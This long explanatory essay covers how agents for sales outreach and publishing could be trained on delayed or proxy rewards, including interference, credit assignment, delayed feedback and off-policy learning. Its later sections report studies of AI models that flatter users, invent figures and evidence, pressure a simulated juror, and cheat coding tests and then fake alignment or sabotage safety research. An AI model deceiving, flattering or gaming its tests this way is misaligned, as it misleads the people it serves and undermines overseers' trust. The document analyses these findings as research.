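A holdout experiment normally assumes that a message to one person doesn't affect anyone else, and that the results don't depend on what other agents do. Statisticians call it interference when the first assumption fails. Both assumptions become less plausible as more companies use agents.

Suppose a company has a sales agent and a marketing agent that write to the same customers:

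| Messages received | Share who buy |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| From the sales agent only | 14% |
| From the marketing agent only | 14% |
| From both | 15% |

If the company tests the sales agent while the marketing agent keeps running, it measures an effect of one percentage point, and testing the marketing agent the same way gives the same result. Both tests are correct, but if the company decides from them that neither agent is worth its cost and switches both off, it loses five points. Crediting each agent with all five points would be equally wrong, because the total would be ten. The company would have to test all four combinations of the two agents being on or off.

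Competitors' agents also affect how well an email works. Gordon and colleagues (2018) point out that an experiment measures an ad's effect given whatever the advertiser and its competitors are doing elsewhere at the time. An email that worked when it was the only one of its kind may do nothing when ten other agents write to the same buyer that week.

Interference can also make an agent look better than it is. If a salesperson has time for 20 meetings a week and the agent fills 15 of them, customers in the holdout group have to wait and some give up. The comparison then counts sales that moved from one group to the other as sales the agent caused. The agent looks worse than it is when a recipient forwards its email to a colleague in the holdout group, who then buys.

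One remedy is to assign whole firms or regions to a group instead of individuals. AEA RCT Registry's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes a trial of AI tools for a technology company's customer-facing employees in which all employees who dealt with a given client firm were in the same group. This reduces interference but requires more people, because colleagues tend to behave alike. With m people per firm and a correlation of ρ between their purchases, the required number grows by a factor of

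1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten people per firm and a correlation of 0.1 between people in the same firm, assigning whole firms to groups multiplies the required sample by 1.9, so detecting a rise in purchases from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 310,000 people in each group. Assigning whole firms also doesn't help with competitors' agents, because a company can't decide whom its competitors contact.

### Which of the agent's steps mattered

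Even if the company has established that its agent causes sales, it still doesn't know which of the agent's steps were good. The agent might research a customer thoroughly, write a dull first email, answer a question well and then send four irritating reminders. Ordinary outcome training gives every step the same final score, so a sale reinforces the reminders too, and a lost sale counts against the good answer.

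As in the bug-repair example, these errors cancel out over enough attempts, but the number needed grows with the length of the task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, a good step can be followed by a bad one that ruins the result, so the same step gets very different scores in different attempts. Second, GRPO subtracts the same group average from every step's score, although the chance of success changes during the task.

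An agent might lose a sale by quoting the wrong price to an interested customer. If 20% of all conversations end in a sale, GRPO gives the mistake a score of −0.2, because it compares the lost sale with the average for all conversations. If 60% of conversations with interested customers end in a sale, comparing the lost sale with that average instead gives −0.6, three times the penalty.

Even comparing attempts is difficult in outreach, because a sales agent can approach each customer for the first time only once. The developer has to compare attempts on different customers, some of whom are easier to sell to than others.

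### Rescoring the steps in hindsight

Hindsight methods go back over the steps once the result is known. They rely on a simple identity:

P(step | success) ÷ P(step) = P(success | step) ÷ P(success)

Suppose an agent offers a phone call in 40% of its conversations, but in 60% of those that end in a sale. The ratio is 1.5, so conversations with the offer are 1.5 times as likely as the average to end in a sale, and the offer deserves more credit than a step that is equally common in all conversations and in those that end in a sale.

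This is easy to calculate for a few standard actions, but an agent rarely writes the same email twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore convert each step into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They compare the usual position of the agent's steps with that of steps from successful attempts, and reward steps that lie in the direction of the successful ones.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the agent's own model as the judge. After an attempt ends, the method adds the result to the information the model had at each step and recalculates the step's probability. It divides the new probability by the original one and scales these ratios so that they average 1 over the attempt. If three steps had probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50%, and adding the result changes these to 30%, 40% and 25%, the weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The method multiplies the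 final reward by each step's weight and compares the outcome with other attempts that passed through the same situation.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way completed 96.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 79.4% of the purchases in a simulated web shop. Both scores were more than five percentage points higher than those of a method that compares steps without hindsight, although that method's scores come from an earlier publication.

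Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, train a second model to predict, from each point in an attempt, the probability p that it will succeed. The basic credit for a step is the change in that probability:

credit for step t = p(t + 1) − p(t)

A step that raises the predicted chance of a sale from 10% to 30% scores 0.2, and one that lowers it from 30% to 25% scores −0.05. The method can also count part of a later change towards the scores of earlier steps. In the team's tests, it raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

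Liu and colleagues tested the usual kind of prediction model, which estimates future reward, by returning to the same point in an attempt, trying different steps and continuing each several times. For early steps, the model ranked the alternatives little better than chance. A company can't run this test on real customers.

The new method also gives its predictions less weight when they explain little of the variation in results. This makes sense for household tasks, whose results are mostly predictable, but less sense for sales, which are hard to predict. If the agent writes equally often to the ready and undecided customers in the example, and the predictor's only information is each type's exact chance of buying, the formula gives its predictions a weight of 0.4%, even though the predicted chances are exactly right.

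### Why hindsight does not settle attribution

If the choice of customer is treated as one of the agent's steps, the same example shows whether these scores can tell sales the agent caused from sales that would have happened anyway. With equal numbers of both customer types, 12.5% of all recipients buy, and 84% of the buyers are ready customers.

| | Ready | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental effect of the message | 1 point | 3 points |
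| Hindsight ratio for choosing this type | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Change in predicted success | +8.5 points | −8.5 points |

Both hindsight scores are biased towards customers who were already ready to buy, as is crediting the last message. They correctly identify the step associated with more sales, but most of those sales would have happened without it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

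The tests of these methods could not have exposed this problem. In the simulated web shop, only the agent buys anything, so it causes every success.

The scores become useful for attribution if the agent sends nothing to some customers, chosen at random, and the company records what those customers buy. If half of each type receive a message, the hindsight ratio for sending one is 1.02 for ready customers (21% ÷ 20.5%) and 1.6 for undecided ones (4% ÷ 2.5%), so the message matters much more to undecided customers. But the customers who receive nothing are a holdout group, and estimating their purchases precisely takes as many people as in any other holdout experiment.

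## Delay: whether results arrive in time to teach the agent

A company with enough customers for a holdout experiment still has to give them time to buy. If that takes 90 days, and the developer updates the agent only when a batch of results is complete, the agent gets about four updates a year. At that rate, a thousand updates would take almost 250 years, whereas a training run on programming problems makes thousands in days or weeks.

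The developer can overlap the batches. If the agent starts a new batch of emails every week, results arrive weekly after the first 13 weeks, which allows 52 updates a year. But each set of results comes from emails sent by a version of the agent that is 13 updates old.

Delayed results can make the agent overreact. Suppose it quotes prices 10% below the best level, and every week the developer corrects half of the error in the latest results. Because those results are 13 weeks old, they show the original error for 13 weeks. After 13 corrections of five percentage points each, prices are 55% above the best level. Later corrections push them too far down, and the swings keep growing. The swings die out only if each correction is less than about 12% of the error. Without the delay, the developer could correct the whole error at once.

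The language model underneath the agent may not stay in use long enough either. According to Epoch AI, the top position on its capability index, which combines results from many tests, changed about every seven weeks (the median from February 2024 to June 2026). If a result takes a year to arrive, the company may already have replaced the model that produced it. The company still has the old emails and their results, but the new model didn't write those emails and doesn't have what the old one learned.

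### Lambert's case for and against

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert considered whether reinforcement learning could work on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. He gave scientific experiments and robotics as typical examples.

The case for training agents on delayed final results rests on experience in mathematics and programming. Many researchers expected that models would need rewards for intermediate steps, but simpler methods that reward the final answer worked better. The same could happen with slower tasks if the algorithms can learn from a single result at the end of millions of tokens. They must also learn from attempts by outdated versions of the model, because some attempts finish much later than others.

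Against this, Lambert is slightly pessimistic on balance. He argues that developers may not know how to set up rewards that make a model better at long tasks. Even with OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses the web and writes long reports, he reads the company's description as saying that the model was trained to browse and use tools on smaller tasks, and that prompting and longer running times produce the full report. He adds that reinforcement learning needs many attempts at similar problems, often in parallel simulations, and that harder real-world tasks rarely allow this.

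His objection about parallel attempts applies less to outreach than to laboratory work, because an agent can send thousands of emails and wait for all the replies at once. A company that sells to a few dozen large customers a year doesn't have this advantage.

### Learning from an outdated version

Several later experiments test how well language models learn from old attempts. The standard correction multiplies each result by

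weight = π_new(text) ÷ π_old(text)

so if the current version would write a particular email twice as often as the old version did, its result counts double. The trouble is that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the current version makes each of an email's 200 tokens just 2% more probable, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. A few such emails can dominate an update.

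In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms as the number of updates from each batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), the model could still learn from old answers and improved quickly at first, but training later collapsed. The collapse came from updates that penalised text the old version of the model had written but the current one would hardly ever write.

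Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, do without the weights. Their method minimises

(β × ln(π_new(y) ÷ π_old(y)) − (r(y) − V))²

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, V is a benchmark calculated from the rewards of several answers to the same problem, and β sets how closely the new version must stay to the old one. An answer that scores above the benchmark thus has a fixed target for how much more probable it should become, and repeating the update doesn't push it past that target. The method worked even when the version writing the answers was about 400 updates behind. It matched a publicly available programming model with about a third as many generated answers.

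*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Ritter and colleagues' method collapsed when β was small and became highly sensitive to old data in tests with lags of 32 to 256 updates.

These results suggest that an agent can still learn from results that an older version of it produced. If a sales agent updates weekly and a result takes 90 days to arrive, the version that produced it is only 13 updates old, far fewer than in Ritter and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used mathematics and programming problems, whose answers stay correct. In 90 days a competitor may cut its prices, or customers may tire of emails written by agents. Correcting for which version wrote an email doesn't account for these changes.

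A developer would also have to find out which settings work. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, says that the effect of old data depends on the workload and recommends trial runs before the main one. If the sales cycle is 90 days, a trial run would take months.

### Stopping too early

Counting only the sales that arrive within a week saves time, but it biases comparisons against messages that produce sales more slowly, because they lose a larger share of their sales.

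Suppose message A offers a small discount, and 1% of readers eventually buy, after an average of 5 days. Message B explains how the product would fit into the customer's business, and 2% eventually buy, after an average of 30 days. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a future buyer is equally likely to buy on any day until she does, the share of readers who have bought after t days is

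p × (1 − e^(−t/m))

where p is the share who ever buy and m is the average delay.

| Days since the message | A: share who have bought | B: share who have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| 14 | 0.94% | 0.75% |
| 21 | 0.99% | 1.01% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.26% |
| 90 | 1.00% | 1.90% |

After a week, message A appears to sell almost twice as well as message B, although it will eventually sell half as much as B. B takes the lead after about 20 days. An agent rewarded for sales within seven days will therefore learn to write messages like A. At seven days, about 8,200 readers are enough to show A, the worse message, ahead by two standard errors.

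### Allowing for sales still to come

Advertisers face this problem whenever they train a model to predict purchases. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, described in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), nearly 59% of purchases came within a day of the click, and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete records would leave the model badly out of date, but training sooner and counting everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer would bias it.

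Chapelle proposed the standard solution in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). One model predicts whether a person will ever buy, and a second predicts how long buyers take. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, explain that Chapelle assumed exponential delays, as in the example. The probability of seeing a purchase after d days is then proportional to

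p × (1/m) × e^(−d/m)

and the probability of seeing no purchase after e days is

(1 − p) + p × e^(−e/m)

The second expression adds the probability that a person will never buy to the probability that they will buy later. Training chooses p and m to make the whole record as probable as possible. A reader who received message B a week ago and hasn't bought still has a 1.6% chance of buying, so the lack of a purchase is only weak evidence that she never will. After 90 days the chance is only 0.1%, and the model can treat her as a non-buyer.

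The timing of the early purchases shows how many are still to come. On day 7, A sells about 30% as much as on day 1, while B still sells 82% as much, so the model can infer that B's buyers are slower. Given these delays, 75.3% of A's eventual sales and 20.8% of B's have arrived by day 7. Dividing each purchase rate so far by the share that has arrived gives the correct final rates, 1% for A and 2% for B.

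But dividing a small number by 0.208 also magnifies the noise. Even if it knows the delays exactly, a company that stops after a week needs nearly five times as many readers to estimate B's sales as precisely as one that waits for every sale. The estimate also depends on the shape of the delays, and the company can't tell from the first week whether many of B's readers are waiting for next year's budget.

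Later methods mostly try to keep the model up to date without training it on too many buyers wrongly labelled as non-buyers. One approach that Yang and colleagues discuss labels every click a non-purchase immediately and corrects the label if a purchase follows. This goes wrong at the start of a sales promotion, when clicks jump and most purchases are still to come. Their own method waits before labelling a click, possibly longer for expensive products, then adds late purchases to the data and reweights the examples to compensate. They show that longer waits reduce the remaining bias, so the method still trades speed for accuracy.

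The correction matters even more in a test that shifts readers towards whichever message seems to be doing better so far, because without it the test would soon stop sending B. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) applies a model of eventual purchases and their delays to such tests.

The most recent of these methods comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delays from purchases as they arrive, including those that follow old clicks. These purchases can misrepresent how long buyers usually take. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the same day and half after 30 days. If a company has doubled its advertising since last month, two-thirds of today's buyers will be fast ones, because the slow ones come from last month's smaller group. *TWICE* therefore adjusts for how many purchases the model predicted from each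 earlier group. In a live test, the system raised purchases by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, and Kuaishou then used it for all its traffic.

This is good evidence that the correction works for advertising, but it might not help message B. To estimate delay, the system sorts clicks into broad groups by characteristics such as industry, type of purchase and device, because very detailed groups contain too few clicks to learn from. Two messages from the same seller would probably fall into the same group and receive the same correction. In the example, 39% of all eventual sales have arrived after a week. Dividing each message's sales by 0.39 gives 1.9% for A and 1.1% for B, so A still wrongly looks better. An agent that keeps inventing new kinds of message will often have this problem, because there is no data yet on how long readers of those messages take to buy.

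Late buyers may also be worth less than early ones. In Casey Accidental's *With Growth, Don't Forget About the Long Term*, a former GrubHub employee recalls that the food delivery company once offered new customers $10 off a $20 order. The results looked great after a week and again after a month. After six months, people who had used the coupon immediately were still good customers, but the many who had waited until it was about to expire were not.

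### Effects that grow slowly

A delay model estimates how many purchases are still to come. It can't help when people gradually change their behaviour in response to the agent's actions.

Google studied such a change in its search advertising. Suppose a results page shows two ads and gets 10 clicks per 100 searches, and adding a third ad raises this to 14. If users then learn to ignore ads, and clicks on each ad fall by a third over the following months, the page gets about 9.3. A two-week test would favour the third ad, even though adding it would reduce clicks in the long run.

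Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this learning. Running an ordinary A/B test longer didn't work well, because seasonal changes and search engine updates had larger effects than the one they were looking for. So after months of showing different ads to two groups, they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned.

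That gives an answer only once the test is over. To watch the change as it happened, they also showed the new ads to a fresh group of users each day, for that day only, and compared this group with the people who had already been seeing the new ads for months. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same rate in each.

Users became less willing to click after seeing poor ads and more willing after seeing good ones. This let the team predict long-term effects from measures available early, such as the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google used the results to change how it ranks ads, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. This reduced revenue substantially at first, but Hohnhold and colleagues report that the eventual effect on the business was positive.

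Each study usually took about three months, so even Google's team had what it called "extremely small data" for these predictions and had to use simple models. The predictions worked for changes in which ads appeared, but the effects of changes in page design were much harder to predict.

From 2014 to 2016, the radio service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, the highest with more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that the effect on listening after 21 months was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown, although the shorter test would have got the direction right. More ads also led more listeners to pay for the ad-free version, so listening hours alone did not capture the whole effect on the company.

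The long-term effect is not always worse. Goli and colleagues cite a study in which more prominent ads increased the use of a search engine, and another in which slightly fewer ads made no difference to a restaurant site. A developer therefore can't multiply every early result by the same factor.

Sometimes an early measure rises because the service has become worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine with poor results. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, and later they leave. An outreach agent rewarded for replies within a day could learn to leave out the price so that people have to write back to ask.

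### A fast reward with a slow correction

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the writer Gwern, makes a general argument for training on a fast proxy and occasionally using slow outcomes to correct it.

Gwern asks the reader to imagine running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions and receives a single yes or no, with no indication of which decisions mattered. Real companies therefore rely on faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These measures can be wrong, but a company that follows bad ones for too long eventually fails, so bankruptcy remains a slow and inefficient check on them.

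DeepMind used the same structure to train a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. During a match, each agent learned from events such as capturing a flag, which gave it far more feedback than the final result. But an agent could collect points for itself while its team lost. After each set of matches, the program therefore replaced the agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more. The alterations included changes to how much reward an agent received for each kind of event, so winning determined which rewards later agents learned from.

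Selection of this kind needs variation and accurate copying. Gwern thinks that companies improve so little through bankruptcy because they can't copy themselves, and a new division may have none of its parent's strengths. Software agents can be copied accurately. But selection also needs many results, and a sale takes months to produce one, compared with minutes for a game of Quake.

If the Salesforce agent's "dozens" of deals were 50, and 30 versions of the agent shared them, each version would average fewer than two. With only two versions, one would have to close nearly 80% more deals than the other, about 32 against 18, for the difference to reach two standard errors. The company could make only about four such comparisons a year.

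The developer could still use those deals to detect a reward that had gone badly wrong. Suppose the agent learns from replies, and past records suggest that the replies it receives should lead to 50 deals in a quarter. If they lead to only 20, the shortfall is very unlikely to be bad luck, and the developer should investigate whether the agent has learned to attract replies from people who won't buy. This slow check can catch a collapse in quality, but it can't catch a 10% decline, because a drop from 50 deals to 45 could easily be chance.

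At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, an agent would be updated 432 times in the 90 days before the first update had a complete result. The developer therefore also needs to limit how much the agent can change between checks. Facebook did something similar with notifications, according to Interconnects' *on the Horizon of applied RL*. The company retrained its notification system daily on tens of millions of records, estimated from past data how each new version would perform, and adjusted how readily the system sent notifications so that its behaviour stayed in line with the previous version. For some types of notification, the result was more user activity and more "meaningful interactions" than under the older system. Such limits make the agent safer but also slow its learning, which reduces the advantage of having a fast proxy.

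It makes sense to use slow results to correct the reward instead of the agent. If a company learns from a year of sales that a reply is worth less than it thought, it can also use that knowledge to train next year's model. Google did this in its ad studies, using a few three-month experiments to get the measure by which it then judged many short ones. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, similarly look for early signs that users will return, because single recommendations are only weakly connected to whether they do. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports that a podcast recommender designed for outcomes that take weeks or months did substantially better than shorter-term approaches.

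These systems serve very large numbers of users, so the slow correction is much more precise than it would be for a single sales team. A software company whose agents write for thousands of businesses could pool results across them, if the businesses agreed and their customers behaved similarly. A small company on its own would have to rely mostly on the proxy.

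## Publishing: whether the measured result contains what matters

A busy site counts thousands of views and shares within hours, so a publishing agent could learn from fresh data several times a day instead of waiting 90 days for results. But the counts don't show whether an article was accurate, whether readers will still trust the site next year, or whether the article harmed someone it mentions.

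### What the view count leaves out

Some of the missing outcomes are measurable but costly. If an editor needs half an hour to check an article's facts, nobody will check every draft in training. The developer can instead have the editor check a random share q of the articles and scale up the penalty for errors:

reward = views − (penalty ÷ q) × (1 if the editor checked the article and found an error, otherwise 0)

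The average penalty is the same as if the editor had checked every article. But when the editor checks only one article in 20, the penalty's variance is about 20 times as large, so the agent learns to be accurate much more slowly than it learns to attract views.

People disagree about other outcomes, such as whether a post is fair. Suppose half the readers of a post about a housing policy call it fair (+1) and half call it unfair (−1). Its average rating is zero, the same as a post that left everybody indifferent. Asking more readers gives a more precise average, but somebody still has to decide whose opinion should count.

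Rare, severe harms, like the occasional large losses of a trading strategy that usually wins, seldom appear in the data. Suppose an article that accuses a named person of wrongdoing earns $30 more in advertising than a cautious one, and one such article in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 libel settlement. The expected loss is $50 per article, so each accusation costs the publisher $20 on average. But a batch of 1,000 such articles has a 90% chance of leading to no settlement.

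### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on what happens to qualities that the measured result leaves out. El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that an audience would prefer, then checked the output for dishonest or harmful content. They use the title to mean gaining competitive success by giving up good behaviour.

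Each text started from a real source: an Amazon description of an electronic product, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. El and Zou used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are small and have public weights. Both were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, the model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Each one commented on the two versions and chose the product to buy, the candidate to vote for or the post to like. El and Zou compared two ways of learning from this. Rejection fine-tuning discards the version that lost the vote and trains the model to imitate the winner, by minimising

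−log π(winning version | source)

With text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each of the 20 audience members wrote about the two versions. These comments include the members' reasons, which might teach the model which part of a pitch worked.

To detect bad behaviour, El and Zou gave each text to GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question. For sales pitches, they asked whether the text involved unfair or deceptive conduct of the kind US consumer law prohibits. For "disinformation", they asked whether the text contained any figure that was not in the source. One source described a watch case without mentioning its material, and the model trained with text feedback advertised "soft and flexible silicone". One news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80.

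According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

### The counts behind the percentages

The simulated customers had to buy one of two products, so total sales could not rise. The 6.3% means the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, where 50% would be an even match. The 7.5% is the same measure for Qwen's social media posts.

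The two sales figures also come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. The two social media figures do belong together, since both come from Qwen trained with text feedback. These are the shares of texts that GPT-4o flagged:

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
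|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| New figures in a campaign speech | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in a speech | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| New figures in a social media post | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
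| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Both kinds of training raised the rate in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate by this measure.

The 14.0% increase is about 27 flagged pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. Chance alone would often produce a difference of about seven, so this increase is not, on its own, evidence of a real effect. The 188.6% increase is about 49 posts instead of 17, a difference of nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, more than 95% of the posts contained no new figures.

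The tests are crude as well. A correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere counts as disinformation, but an invented quotation without a number doesn't. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgements on 20 texts per question. GPT-4o's answers matched the human judgements on 18 of the 20 sales pitches, but a sample this small can't confirm a change of three pitches in a thousand.

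### What a simulated audience cannot show

GPT-4o-mini never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the material isn't silicone, return the product, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. In a real market, these reactions would reduce the reward for lying, at least where buyers can check the claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented information. The simulation also leaves out people who never see the text but are harmed by it, such as someone a post falsely accuses.

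The choice of audience also affects the results. The example biographies in the paper include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the harm was less consistent. Averaged over both models and both methods, deceptive pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while new figures in speeches did not increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The share of Qwen's posts with new figures still rose under text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

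In one test with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' rate. This suggests that the simulation was a reasonable guide to first impressions. The participants had no way of knowing which descriptions were true, so the test doesn't show how buyers react once they find out.

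How much of this is due to competition is also debatable. In training, a model's two versions competed only with each other, and no rival company forced it to exaggerate. A publisher with no competitors would create the same incentive if it trained its model on likes. The experiment therefore supports concern about using audience approval as a reward more directly than it supports the "race to the bottom" between companies that El and Zou describe.

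### The prosecutor who invents evidence

A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used stronger training and found a much larger effect. Its experiment is a game based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model, the prosecutor, has three rounds to persuade a second model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor may use only evidence from a fixed list, which makes invented claims much easier to identify than in an open debate. The prosecutor's reward is the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for the correct format.

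The Qwen3-4B model initially raised a stubborn juror's probability, which starts at 10%, by 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the increase was 86 points, and the model's invented claims had risen from about one per game to more than six. The model also pressed the juror more, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". It behaved worse with the stubborn juror than with a neutral one, presumably because honest evidence alone moved the stubborn juror less.

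Honest argument could also have earned reward. Across 8,800 games, after allowing for differences between cases and prompts, Wei and colleagues found that larger gains tended to go with logical appeals, but also with misrepresentation, pressure and false information. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training could reinforce whichever ones the model found first.

Some of the false claims may not have been deliberate. When the researchers extracted them and asked the model whether each was true of the case, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones on the same claims. All versions made more mistakes when they answered mid-trial, as the prosecutor. A publishing agent trained on how often its work is shared might similarly get worse at noticing that a striking detail isn't in its notes.

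Not every experiment finds such an increase. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training on an outcome reward produced no clear increase in deception, although some estimates were up to 8 percentage points higher. The training was limited in scale, so a longer run might have had a larger effect. Training also doesn't create all of the dishonesty, since the untrained model had a deception rate of 51% when it had an incentive to deceive. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 12.6% of the emails between rival agents in the Vending-Bench Arena as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. The agents had not been trained to succeed in the simulation.

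### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Most evidence from real readers comes from ranking, where an algorithm chooses among posts that people have already written. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). At the time, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

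In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Because everyone rated both lists, the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom people choose to follow.

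The results are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

| Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
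| Reader wants to see such tweets, political ones | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the algorithm was a success by that measure. But overall, users hardly preferred the tweets it selected, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it.

One alternative is to reward what readers say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking roughly 20 tweets for each person by that person's own ratings. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the hostility it removed was attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' preferences can correct a measure that serves readers badly, but they don't reflect the interests of the people a post attacks.

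The study captures a single moment. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and an immediate reaction to a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. However, Twitter's algorithm could only choose among existing tweets, while a publishing agent that writes its own posts could learn to produce angrier ones than any in that pool.

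### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake with direct ratings instead of clicks when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

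Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to OpenAI, together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 less than an honest one on the main reward but 0.3 more on user ratings, and the ratings have a weight of w. The advantage of flattery is then

−0.1 + 0.3w

which becomes positive as soon as w exceeds one third. Below that weight, training makes flattery rarer, and just above it, training makes flattery more common. A developer who raises the weight a little at a time may see no warning before the change.

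Before launch, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

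The A/B test missed the flattery because, like the reward, it relied on whether users liked the answers, so a model trained to be liked was bound to do well. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. That is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the ratings and keeps the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

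### Whether dishonest habits spread

An agent that learns to exaggerate headlines might exaggerate only there, or it might become less honest in general. The strongest evidence for a general effect comes from programming. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned to pass coding tests by cheating. They then pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

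Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that the only way to pass was to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The instructions hinted at how to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had discovered cheating did it almost every time. These models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where the model could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role. Models that never learned to cheat did not change in this way.

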